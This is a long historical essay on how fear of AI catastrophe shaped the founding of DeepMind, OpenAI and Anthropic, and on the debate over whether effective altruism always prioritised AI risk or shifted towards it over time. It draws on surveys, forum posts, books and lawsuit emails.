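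The book opens with a fable that Ough retells. Some sparrows decide to raise an owl to help them build nests. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle thinks they should first learn how to tame owls, but the others go off to look for an egg. Bostrom left the story unfinished.

Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates also praised it, and said in January 2015 that he did not understand why some people were not concerned. Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject.

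In February 2015, in the first of two blog posts on machine intelligence, Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In the second, he recommended that governments regulate it. He thanked Dario Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, among others, for reading drafts. So Altman was already reading Bostrom and in touch with people from effective altruism and MIRI ten months before OpenAI was announced.

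The endorsements suggest that powerful people had heard the argument, but not necessarily that they had accepted all of it. Bostrom had warned that rival teams in a race would be tempted to neglect safety, yet within 18 months two of his most prominent admirers had started a rival team.

### Puerto Rico

In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought together AI researchers from universities and companies and people who had been worrying about AI for years at a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The organisers kept journalists out so that researchers could discuss the subject without ending up in the news. Hassabis, Legg, Musk, Bostrom and Stuart Russell all took part. Katja Grace, who also attended, remembers noticing that more people, and more prominent ones, had become interested.

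The open letter that followed was cautious. It said that AI might help end disease and poverty, and called for research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial". An attached document listed problems ranging from unemployment and the law on driverless cars to the control of superintelligence. The letter itself did not mention extinction. Thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking and all three founders of DeepMind.

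That wording probably explains the number of signatures. A researcher could support the letter without believing Bostrom's argument, so the list is weak evidence of how many believed it. But the letter made it respectable for someone with a career in machine learning to say they worked on safety, which removed a problem that had held back Legg's recruiting. Musk's gift for research followed within days.

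### The founding of OpenAI

Metz and colleagues begin their history with a quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday party, held at a California resort in July 2015. Page described a future in which many kinds of intelligence competed and the best ones won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", somebody who unfairly favours his own species, and Musk later described this as the last straw. A few weeks later, Musk had a dinner with Altman and several researchers that led to OpenAI. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the party in 2013.

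If the quarrel happened in 2015, it cannot have started the project, because emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Altman had already proposed it. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". In June he sent a fuller plan in which safety would be a "first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to all of it.

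Altman's email sets out how someone afraid of AI could decide to build it. The reasoning depends on the claim that nobody can stop the technology, which Altman asserted without argument two or three months after calling for regulation. It also depends on the belief that the new team would be more careful than Google, which had just bought a company whose founders believed the same about themselves.

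Musk also had other motives: he had lost DeepMind to Google and disliked Page's optimism. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby described OpenAI's founding mainly as a competitive man's response to a failed bid. The emails from the lawsuit support both fear and rivalry as motives. Early in 2016 Musk told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that it would be very bad news if it won. In September 2017 two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that they shared his worry about Hassabis creating a dictatorship with AGI. For the same reason, they did not want a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. Musk left the following February, after the others refused to let him take control and merge OpenAI with Tesla.

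These messages are valuable because the writers were not addressing the public. But the parties to a lawsuit chose which ones to publicise, and each side chose those that made the other look worse. The messages show that the founders talked about catastrophe among themselves, but not how much of the decision came from that fear and how much from wanting to build the technology themselves.

### What other AI researchers thought

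Founders and donors were a tiny part of the field. In 2016 Grace, who had started AI Impacts two years earlier, led a survey of machine learning researchers. Her team wrote to all 1,634 people who had published papers at the two main machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (about 21%) replied.

Researchers in the survey estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined estimate was a 50% chance of this within 45 years. Researchers then assumed such machines existed and divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median probability was 5% for the worst outcome and 20% for the best. Of those asked about research on reducing the risks, 48% wanted society to give it a higher priority and 12% a lower one.

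Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey twice:

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of such machines by | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

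More than three quarters of the researchers did not reply in each of these years, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. The researchers also had no settled view on the subject. In 2016 the team asked some of them when machines could take over every task and others when machines could take over every occupation, and the answers were 45 years and 122 years respectively. The two should have been close, because a machine that did every task better could presumably do every job. The 5% is therefore a rough expression of concern rather than a measure of the danger, but it shows that by 2016 many researchers outside the movement would not rule out a catastrophe.

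The survey received what Grace calls a "shocking amount of media attention", and by one measure it was the 16th most discussed academic paper of 2017.

### From GiveWell to Anthropic

Amodei's route was different from Musk's or Altman's. His sister Daniela says he was a GiveWell enthusiast in 2007 or 2008, before he worked on AI. In 2010 he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog and became the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who later joined Anthropic, was the 67th. Amodei later shared a house with Karnofsky and Christiano.

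Amodei was clearly part of the early movement, but on its charitable side. In 2011 he told Tallinn that the danger might not exist. He may also have heard about it from Legg, who told Patel that he had known Amodei since "2005 or something" and that they had talked about AGI safety on and off. By June 2016 Amodei was the first-named author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which translated the worry into questions for machine learning researchers, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase in its way. Public documents record less about how Amodei changed his mind than about how Karnofsky did.

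Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and led its work on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text. He objected to the commercial direction it took after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Five people told Metz and colleagues that he and others had asked the board to remove Altman. When that failed, they left, and in 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic. Its early investors included Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

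Anthropic has since played down its connection to the movement. In 2025 its president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired that she was not an expert on effective altruism and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". She is married to Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January. Askell told the magazine that some people at the company were effective altruists, but that effective altruism was not a theme of the organisation. The Standard reports that Dario Amodei says he is not part of the movement.

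Many effective altruists found this evasive. They pointed out that the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was then one of the trustees who could choose Anthropic's directors. An employee who does identify with the movement thought the quotations were misleading on their own, and that a journalist might have chosen them for that reason. The employee considered Anthropic far closer to effective altruism than almost any other large company, though not nearly as close as an actual effective altruist organisation, and noted that much of the fiercest opposition to Anthropic also comes from effective altruists.

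A history of Anthropic should include GiveWell, the pledge and the shared house, because several of its founders, early staff and investors came to know one another through them in the 2010s. That is true whatever the Amodeis call themselves now, though they are entitled to decide that, and people do leave movements.

### Did company chiefs invent the danger to sell AI?

Grace disputes the belief that the heads of AI companies made up the threat of extinction to make their products seem powerful. She has often met this belief, and people have explained it to her condescendingly. She replied by listing what she remembers from earlier years. In 2009 she was arguing about AI with people in the Bay Area. In 2011 she began a doctorate, hoping to get a job at Bostrom's institute. In 2014 she was studying how scientists had dealt with earlier dangers, including the physicist Leo Szilard's early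 concern about nuclear weapons. At the time, most people around her thought the risks from AI were at least a decade away, and they disagreed about whether it was futile to start working on them so soon.

Grace wrote the list years later and has an interest in defending her own field, but other people's records from the time agree with it. On 31 August 2011, the physics blog post *Will AI cause the extinction of humans* (2011) described a talk Tallinn had given at a Copenhagen conference the day before, in which he said that once people created an AI superior to themselves, it would wipe them out. The writer did not know what to make of this and asked readers. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalls sharing a taxi there that summer with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as of cancer or heart disease. Neither writer belonged to Grace's circle.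 Yudkowsky published his essays even earlier, when there was nothing to advertise.

The claim is therefore false if taken literally, but two of the early witnesses did have a stake in the industry. Legg was running DeepMind when he called AI the century's greatest risk, and Tallinn became an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Their warnings were unlikely to attract ordinary customers or investors. Mallaby says that Thiel's partners grew impatient with DeepMind because it had no product, and talk of human extinction would probably not have reassured them.

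But fear could attract an unusual investor. Hassabis's remark about Mars led Musk to invest in DeepMind, whatever Hassabis intended by it. Telling a billionaire that a technology could destroy the world also tells him how powerful it is. Mallaby had planned to be tactful about comparing AI with nuclear weapons, but the founders brought up the comparison themselves. Altman pointed out that he shares a birthday with Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. Hassabis was pleased that his first office was near where Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

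A more careful critic could therefore accept Grace's dates and still argue that company leaders now exploit a fear they did not invent. Her memories don't rule this out, because they are about where the idea came from. The founders' private emails are better evidence against it, at least for OpenAI's first years, because the company had no customers to impress. They are less useful for judging what a company says once it has products to sell.

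### Did people who feared AI speed it up?

The Economist made nearly the opposite charge in an October 2026 leader, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* and translated in Infobae's *La idea más importante del siglo* (2026). The leader argues that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed that people who understood the dangers should control the technology. It says they "probably accelerated AI's progress" by creating more laboratories, and so more competition, but doesn't estimate by how much.

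The description fits Anthropic well but is too simple for OpenAI, whose main instigators, Musk and Altman, were not effective altruists. Open Philanthropy's $30 million came more than a year after the founding and equaled 3% of the $1 billion other backers had promised. Metz and colleagues also fail to separate effective altruists from others who feared AI when they describe Yudkowsky's followers as people who called themselves rationalists "or, in later years, effective altruists". The charge is more accurate if it covers everyone who feared AI, including Musk, but it should then begin with DeepMind, which the leader does not mention.

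Each company was partly a reaction to the one before. Yudkowsky's introduction brought DeepMind its first major investor, Thiel, and Mallaby thinks nobody else at the time was "crazy enough" to take his place. Google bought DeepMind, Musk and Altman started OpenAI so that Google would not be the first to build advanced AI, and Amodei's group left OpenAI to develop AI more carefully. If Hassabis had failed to raise money in 2010, this particular sequence would not have happened.

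Something similar might have happened anyway. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at Toronto trained a network to recognise objects in photographs so accurately that it surprised other scientists. They then auctioned their services. DeepMind dropped out early, and Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid the price up to $44 million. Large companies were already competing for AI researchers three years before OpenAI existed, for commercial reasons unrelated to Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

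Legg conceded to Patel that DeepMind had accelerated AI's capabilities, but he found it very hard to say what would have happened without the company. He noted that DeepMind had no part in ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures behind Hinton's result, and that researchers about to publish an idea often find that someone else has had it too. He also thought DeepMind's safety papers had given a fringe subject some credibility. Legg is not a neutral judge, but his admission that DeepMind accelerated AI is more credible because it went against his interest.

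AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players in 2016, about ten years earlier than experts had expected. The experts may have been wrong about how hard the problem was, so the early win does not mean that DeepMind moved the field forward by ten years.

Clearer evidence of acceleration comes from the end of 2022. By Mallaby's account, DeepMind had been relaxed about OpenAI for seven years. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Hassabis told Mallaby "this is war", and Google hurried out a chatbot. So competition from a laboratory founded partly out of fear did make another company act faster. Effective altruists did not start that rush, since Amodei's group had already left OpenAI. Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 but had held it back.

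Safety research contributed to ChatGPT as well. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for teaching an AI a goal that nobody can write down exactly. A person watches two short clips of the AI's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns from many such choices to predict what the person would prefer, and the AI trains to score well on those predictions. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons. Christiano had worked on the idea because he wanted machines to do what people actually want. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, which had been good at continuing a text but unreliable at following instructions. The result was ChatGPT, which 100 million people were using every week within a year of its release.

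## Was AI risk there from the start, or did effective altruism change course?

In August 2022 MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book arguing for longtermism. Many people knew effective altruists as frugal donors who bought malaria nets, and wondered when they had started worrying about AI and the distant future. Members gave conflicting answers, and so did outsiders.

In *EA 1.0 and EA 2.0* (2022), DMMF, who had been loosely involved in the movement for over a decade, thought it had become something quite different. DMMF drew up a chart comparing 2011 to 2021 with 2022 onwards. According to the chart, effective altruists had first promoted malaria nets, relied on strong evidence and expected one another to live cheaply, but now promoted work on AI, relied on speculative arguments and accepted lavish spending. One commenter called the change a "180-degree shift". Another, who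 builds AI models for a living, could not tell which AI safety charities were effective and so felt less confident about giving to them.

Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI, says that poverty, animal welfare, the long-term future and building the movement itself were all major themes by the first EA Summit in 2013, and probably for a few years before that. On his account, the balance between these causes shifted gradually, so he considers the usual story of a recent "pivot to longtermism" mostly wrong, or at least wrong about how sudden the change was.

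Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student in development policy at the University of Antwerp, gives a third account in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023). She agrees with Muehlhauser that AI was there from the start, but argues that the movement's leaders always cared most about existential risk and used the issue of poverty to win the public's trust and find recruits.

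### Gleiberman's case

Gleiberman read the movement's websites for four years without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 documents and analysed 4,836 of them, including 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia. Others were tax forms, course syllabuses, talks and deleted web pages that she recovered from internet archives. She did not interview members, because the Centre for Effective Altruism coaches them on talking to outsiders and she expected them to be more candid among themselves. Her reason is sensible, but without interviews she could not ask the writers what they had meant.

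In her account, the movement produced "public-facing" material for general readers and "core" material for leaders and committed members. Both used the same phrases, which newcomers and insiders understood differently:

| Phrase | What a newcomer understood | What a committed member understood |
|---|---|---|
| Helping others impartially | It doesn't matter which country people live in | It doesn't matter which century people live in |
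| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials | Estimates of expected value that rest partly on subjective probabilities |
| Taking unusual ideas seriously | Deworming pills may help pupils more than books | AI safety may matter more than poverty |
| The most effective charities | Those GiveWell recommends | MIRI, Bostrom's institute and similar organisations |

Because the words stayed the same, people could move from the first meaning to the second in small steps. Gleiberman calls this a "credibility bridge". The Centre described recruitment as a funnel, with a large audience at the top and a small committed core at the bottom.

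She has good evidence that some founders cared about existential risk early on. Ord has written that he thinks Bostrom told him about it on the day they met in 2003, six years before Giving What We Can launched. Bostrom also helped create the group's first logo. Beckstead, who helped start its first American branch in 2010, talked to reporters about poverty while working on a dissertation about the overwhelming importance of the far future.

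Her most damaging quotation about the early years comes from Felicifia in 2011. A high-school student remarked that 80,000 Hours seemed to talk only about saving lives. A leader of Giving What We Can, writing as "Utilitymonster", replied that this was exactly right, and that the group should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" and move resources there if an excellent opportunity came up. Utilitymonster guessed that 10–15% of the society's ordinary members were already heavily interested in existential risk.

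In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it raised visibility and eventually got more people involved in "the actual plot". Two years later he argued that existential risk could not be the movement's public face, because the only thing people immediately understood as good was "sending money to Africa". Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, agreed that they should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2018 Jonas Vollmer said that his fundraising group, Raising for Effective Giving, put the long-term future first but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities.

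Some members disliked this. The blogger Ozy Brennan complained in 2017 that people who gave only to MIRI were writing introductory articles about poverty. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was happy to find that the leading members cared most about the far future, but felt uneasy that it took up so little of the introductory material. "With some exaggeration", Kulveit wrote, the arrangement resembled "a conspiracy or a church". Gleiberman also quotes a member named Jeremy, who joined because of GiveWell's charities and took several years to accept longtermism, but "never felt duped".

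These posts are strong evidence that influential people wanted to play down AI in public, but much weaker evidence that the founders had planned this from the beginning. Yudkowsky's main loyalty was to MIRI, and Alexander was a blogger with no power over the Oxford charities. Most of the bluntest remarks date from 2013 or later, when the movement already had its name. Gleiberman also prioritized posts by leaders and posts about how to present the movement, so her sample was bound to include a lot of talk about presentation, and it can't show how many members agreed.

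GiveWell fits Gleiberman's theory badly. She quotes Karnofsky telling GiveWell's board in 2013 that he had never believed evidence was the only path to doing the most good. But someone can be willing to take risks with donations without caring about AI, and Karnofsky had published his long critique of the Singularity Institute only eight months earlier.

### Weiss-Blatt's version

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt drew on Gleiberman's dissertation for a harsher article in Techdirt, *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*. She calls the poverty message a "mirage" and the movement a "Trojan horse", and claims that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. Gleiberman doesn't go that far. She has no doubt that everyone in the movement sincerely believes they are doing good, and she thinks many of the people who joined to fight poverty do admirable work.

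The earliest post that Weiss-Blatt quotes is from 2011, four years after GiveWell started and two years after Giving What We Can launched, so it can't show what anyone planned at the start.

Weiss-Blatt also relies on a comment that MacAskill posted on LessWrong in November 2012. He was considering whether it was good to save a life in a poor country, given that the person would go on to eat meat. Suppose the benefit to that person is N. He guessed that the extra animal suffering might be worth −10N. But the survivor would also speed up technological progress very slightly, which would benefit people for as long as humanity lasted, and he put that at something like 1,000N. The total is

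N − 10N + 1,000N = 991N

so saving the life was a good thing to do. He then added in brackets that "if you take the arguments about x-risk seriously", reducing that risk dwarfs the relief of poverty. Weiss-Blatt quotes the whole sentence once, but at the end of the article repeats only the second half, without the "if".

The full comment shows MacAskill's view of poverty in a better light than the article does, but it fits poorly with his later account of how his views changed. In 2022 he said he had tried to write the case for longtermism "that would have convinced me a decade ago". A decade earlier, he was already arguing that nearly all the value of saving a life came from its effects on the distant future. He had changed his mind at some point, since he remembers thinking Ord was "literally insane" for worrying about existential risk when they first met. But he had mostly done so by 2012,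 long before most of his readers heard about it.

### Did anyone hide it?

Gleiberman herself says the interest in AI was "hidden in plain sight". The forum posts she quotes were on public websites, mostly under the writers' own names. Beckstead may have talked to reporters about poverty, but in 2010 he also defended existential risk charities on GiveWell's blog, where many readers donated to poverty charities. In August 2013 he and Singer published an article about preventing human extinction.

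People who preferred other causes argued back in public. In early 2013 Peter Hurford and Ash planned a defence of poverty as a cause against rivals including animal welfare, existential risk and other work on the far future. Progress was slow, so they put their draft online and invited anyone to edit it. That summer Hurford also wrote three LessWrong posts about existential risk and the far future, according to the *Timeline of effective altruism*. In *Is existential risk reduction a good use of resources?*, a local organiser named Giles invited people to a meeting on whether such work was "sane and altruistic". Giles described effective altruism as a "friendly alliance" between people who put existential risk first and people who favoured more conventional causes.

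Defenders also say that people reach different answers to the movement's central question. Someone who thinks nobody can influence the far future will probably give to GiveWell's charities, whereas someone who thinks people can influence it, and that future people matter equally, may choose AI. Members could therefore change causes without anyone tricking them. Several, including Karnofsky and Julia Wise, explained at length why they had done so.

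That is a fair answer to the charge of a secret plan, but it doesn't help people who felt steered. Sam Hilton, who organised local groups, wrote in 2020 about having suspected an 80,000 Hours career coach of a "hidden agenda" to push AI work. A 2019 guide for organisers acknowledged that newcomers who came to hear about poverty might feel misled if the events were mostly about something more speculative, and recommended mentioning a wide range of causes from the start. Gleiberman treats this advice as image management, but following it would also have given newcomers a more accurate picture of the movement.

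By then the Centre had begun to worry that its simple public message attracted the wrong people. Kerry Vaughan, who worked there, argued in 2017 that the mass media reduced effective altruism to earning as much as possible and giving it to GiveWell's charities. Vaughan wanted to reach fewer people and explain the ideas properly, preferably face to face. Some leaders now thought the poverty image was doing harm, even if they had once found it useful.

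### The Summit and the debate of 2013

The 2013 Summit ran from 30 June to 6 July in the San Francisco Bay Area. Commenters on *Did Peter Thiel give the keynote address at an EA conference* name Singer, Karnofsky, Tallinn and Thiel as the keynote speakers. Singer and Karnofsky were known for their work on giving to the poor, while Tallinn and Thiel were two of MIRI's largest donors. This line-up is good evidence for Muehlhauser's view that all the main causes were present early, but it may exaggerate how evenly members divided their support, because the main organiser was Leverage Research, which Thiel also funded, and MIRI was based in the Bay Area.

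*Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), which announced the next year's event on LessWrong, described existential risk reduction as part of the movement "more than ever". The announcement was open about the cause, at least on a site where it was already popular, and the wording suggests that the cause's importance was still growing.

Katja Grace remembers a 2013 debate in Britain, at a weekend away held by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Three speakers argued for working on global poverty, animal welfare and extinction risk. Extinction risk won, in that more of the audience moved towards it than away from it, but a side can win that way with only minority support. Grace gives no vote counts. She worked at MIRI for part of that year, so she probably welcomed the result.

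Still, the debate is hard to reconcile with the idea that a poverty movement discovered AI in the later 2010s. It took place two years before Open Philanthropy's first AI grant, and the audience heard the case for each cause before changing their minds. The debate fits Gleiberman's account better, because people who spend a weekend at such an event are already fairly committed, and what they heard there tells us little about what a stranger would have learned from a newspaper.

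### What the public saw in 2015 and 2016

Most newcomers to effective altruism learned about poverty. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* came out in 2015 and became the most popular introduction to the movement. He later described it as "all about" how to improve the lives of the extreme poor, for example with malaria nets. That description is slightly too narrow, since a late chapter on choosing causes also covers other problems, including global catastrophes. But a reader could easily finish the book without suspecting that MacAskill had been writing about the overwhelming importance of existential risk three years earlier. Of all the evidence about newcomers, this book best supports Gleiberman's argument.

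Singer's book of the same year, *The Most Good You Can Do*, supports her less well. Its final chapter explains Bostrom's argument about extinction and MIRI's case for making AI friendly. Singer treated them as the "further reaches" of philosophical conversation, and told readers not to mind if such discussions led in strange directions. Gleiberman thinks Singer had not realised that his younger allies took these ideas seriously. By 2019 Singer was expressing alarm about how much they cared about the far future.

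Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who favoured GiveWell's charities, attended EA Global, the movement's main conference, at Google's offices in California that August. He came away worried, reporting that a movement which had begun mostly with global poverty was becoming more and more concerned with an AI apocalypse. He concentrated on a panel featuring Musk and Bostrom. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply to his article, said that just before that panel the audience had heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money towards education, development and renewable energy. It also listed four organisations that still focused on poor countries, including GiveWell and Giving What We Can.

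Matthews's report, written at the time, shows that the complaint about effective altruism changing course was already seven years old when DMMF drew up the chart. Many outsiders noticed the change in 2022, but it had begun earlier. The report is also evidence against a hidden agenda, since the organisers put AI on the main stage with a journalist present. Still, Matthews's surprise suggests that even someone who followed the movement closely had not expected to hear so much about AI.

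The next year's conference also covered both AI safety and poverty. On 6 August 2016, EA Global (2016) offered a session on MIRI's logical induction work and, less than two hours later, a panel called "The End of Poverty", which Singer opened remotely.

### What members said in surveys

Public books and conference stages show what organisers chose to present, while surveys record what members themselves said. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues concluded that poverty was the clear leader among causes. A commenter on the survey thought this misleading, and the result does depend on the categories. Poverty had 579 supporters, AI risk 332 and animals 296. But when Hurford and colleagues combined work on the movement itself with rationality and research into causes, that group came first, with 616.

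The sample probably overstates AI's popularity, because Hurford and colleagues advertised the survey on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. Of the members who replied, 31% had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. Even in this group, 211 people had given to the Against Malaria Foundation and only 77 to MIRI. Clearly, their concern about poverty was more than a public front, and AI was already one of their causes.

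Later surveys suggest that the movement shifted towards AI risk gradually. Global poverty had a clear lead in 2015. Three years later it was still ahead, but by much less, when Rethink Priorities' *EAS2018 Cause Selection* counted together everyone who put AI, biosecurity, nuclear security or another existential risk first. By 2024 AI risk and global health were level, with about 70% of members considering each a top or near-top priority, according to Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. AI's rating had risen steadily since 2015.

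The categories remain a problem, because people don't always support a cause for the reason its label suggests. In Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*, 46% of the members who had put climate change first chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad area. The averages can also change without anyone changing their mind, if people who care about poverty leave and people who care about AI join. But some members did change their minds, since many of those surveyed in 2019 reported having switched causes.

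The difference between highly engaged and less engaged members is the best statistical evidence for Gleiberman's account. In an earlier round of the *EA Survey*, 47% of highly engaged members put only a longtermist cause first, and 13% put only a cause with nearer benefits first. Among less engaged members, the figures were 26% and 31%. In 2024, highly engaged members wanted 39% of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes, while the rest wanted 30%.

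So the movement did have a core with different priorities from its wider following, though the figures can't show why. People may have found the arguments convincing once they had spent time on them, or picked up the views of their new friends. Those who still put reducing poverty first may also have seen less reason to stay closely involved when they could simply donate to GiveWell's charities.

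### Where the money went

Donations are another measure of what the movement valued. A commenter on *EA 1.0 and EA 2.0* calculated that global health's share of the movement's funding fell from nearly all in 2012 to 54% in 2022, although every major cause received more money than before. The 2012 figure depends on which organizations are counted, because MIRI alone raised about $1 million in donations that year. Muehlhauser and Gleiberman both include MIRI in the movement's early history, and anyone who does so should also count its income.

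More recent totals are hard to compare. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) at first reported that funding had fallen steadily since 2022 and that AI was displacing global health. Readers then pointed out missing grants and funding sources, and the author withdrew some of these conclusions. The added data showed that GiveWell's funding had not fallen, though it had not grown as fast as the rest.

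*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) estimates that about half the money now goes to global health, 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks and 10% to animal welfare. The share for catastrophic risks was about 20% in 2024. These figures count strongly against Weiss-Blatt's claim that helping the poor was a mirage, since global health still receives more money than any other cause. They also confirm the direction of change that DMMF described.

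But money is a poor guide to what most members think. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell account for about 80% of the total, and GiveWell gives only to global health. The growing share for catastrophic risks therefore depends heavily on Coefficient Giving's decisions and is barely affected by thousands of ordinary donors.

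## Where do journalists and scholars begin the story?

Where a writer starts the story partly determines whether AI looks like the original purpose of these movements or a later distraction. Larissa MacFarquhar's *Strangers Drowning* (2015), a book about people who go to extremes to help strangers, includes a chapter on Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman, a married couple who gave away much of what they earned. MacFarquhar relied on long interviews, and her other subjects include parents who had adopted 20 children and a man who had founded a leprosy colony in India. Alongside them, effective altruism looks like a new form of a very old kind of goodness, and AI hardly comes into it. She concluded that not everybody should live like this, but that the world needs some people who do.

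Gideon Lewis-Kraus's 2022 New Yorker profile of MacAskill begins at Cambridge, where MacAskill drank a lot of beer and climbed roofs at night until he came across Singer's essay in a seminar. Lewis-Kraus spent time with MacAskill and spoke to other members of the movement. In his account, MacAskill takes Singer's argument seriously, helps build a movement around it, and then has to cope with his colleagues' growing interest in the far future and with Bankman-Fried's money.

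The Economist's leader of October 2026, reprinted in Hindustan Times, also starts with charity. It describes an ethical doctrine "cooked up by philosophers in Oxford" in the 2000s to make giving more cost-effective, and says this doctrine later blended with online rationalism. It leaves out GiveWell, which was founded before the Oxford groups. The leader concludes that the movement is admirable but dangerous.

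A story that begins with Singer's drowning child thought experiment naturally centers on Singer, Ord and MacAskill. AI appears late in that story, so it seems that someone must have introduced it, and the rationalists and rich donors are the obvious candidates.

### Starting with Yudkowsky, or with the companies

Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) begins with a remark by Paul Crowley, the rationalist who had questioned Karnofsky on GiveWell's blog in 2010. Crowley told Chivers that he did not expect Chivers's children to die of old age, because AI would either kill them or make ageing a solvable problem. Chivers interviewed rationalists and described Yudkowsky's move from the Extropians' list to LessWrong. He concluded that the rationalists weren't a cult and came to take their fear of AI seriously.

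A hostile 2026 critique from the left in The New Republic also begins with Yudkowsky. It calls him a "movement figurehead" of effective altruism with a messianic view of himself, and names his Harry Potter novel as a common way into both movements. That description fits the rationalists better than effective altruists, only 31% of whom had first heard of the movement through LessWrong in the 2014 survey. Yudkowsky had written a year earlier that most of effective altruism mattered only as a means to his own cause, so "figurehead" seems a poor description of his role.

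Other books start with the companies. Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), which draws on interviews with more than 400 people, opens in December 2012 with Geoffrey Hinton travelling to the conference where he would auction his services. Its heroes are the researchers who kept working on neural networks when few others believed in the approach. Yudkowsky is a minor character who matters mainly because he helped DeepMind's founders meet Thiel.

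Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) opens in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Hao interviewed about 260 people, more than 90 of whom had worked at OpenAI, and compares AI companies to colonial empires that take other people's labour and resources. She presents people who fear AI largely as one faction in the industry, opposed to another that wants to go faster. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography based on more than 250 interviews, including some with Altman, begins in the same month. Its first scene is the birthday dinner where Thiel, who had funded Yudkowsky for years and then turned against him, told Altman that Yudkowsky had programmed half of Altman's staff.

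Writers who start in 2023 want to explain a fight over a company, so they look for its causes in the past. They have little reason to cover people who worried about AI but weren't involved with a company, or people who bought malaria nets.

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, went back further in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He traced the futures that technology billionaires promise, such as space colonies and endless life, to Kurzweil, the Extropians and old science fiction. He argued that much of the science is wrong and that the promises serve the people who make them. Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, from the same year, covers some of the same early figures, including Bostrom, but presents them as pioneers trying to prevent disasters.

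### The TESCREAL argument

The most ambitious account that begins before the Extropians comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who had spent ten years among longtermists. In a conversation transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they explain that Gebru had proposed a paper on how eugenics influenced the pursuit of AGI. Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human population, historically by controlling who has children. Whenever they mentioned someone like Bostrom, they had to list every movement he belonged to before making their point, so Torres made an acronym out of seven of these movements.

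The dates and names below come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of Gebru and Torres's April 2024 paper.

| Ideology | Central belief | Beginning | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to transcend human limits | Word 1957, movement late 1980s | Julian Huxley, Max More, Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit | 1988 | More, Tom Morrow |
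| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will transform history | Word 1991 | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Our descendants should remake the universe | 2010 | Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | 2009 | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
| Effective altruism | People should do the most good they can, by calculation | 2011 | MacAskill, Ord |
| Longtermism | The far future matters more than almost anything today | Late 2010s | Bostrom, MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

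The argument begins with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Galton and his followers wanted people they considered fit to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer. California forcibly sterilised people under such a policy from 1909 to 1979. Some eugenicists hoped that the human species could transcend itself as well as improve. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, who became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, used the word "transhumanism" for this idea.

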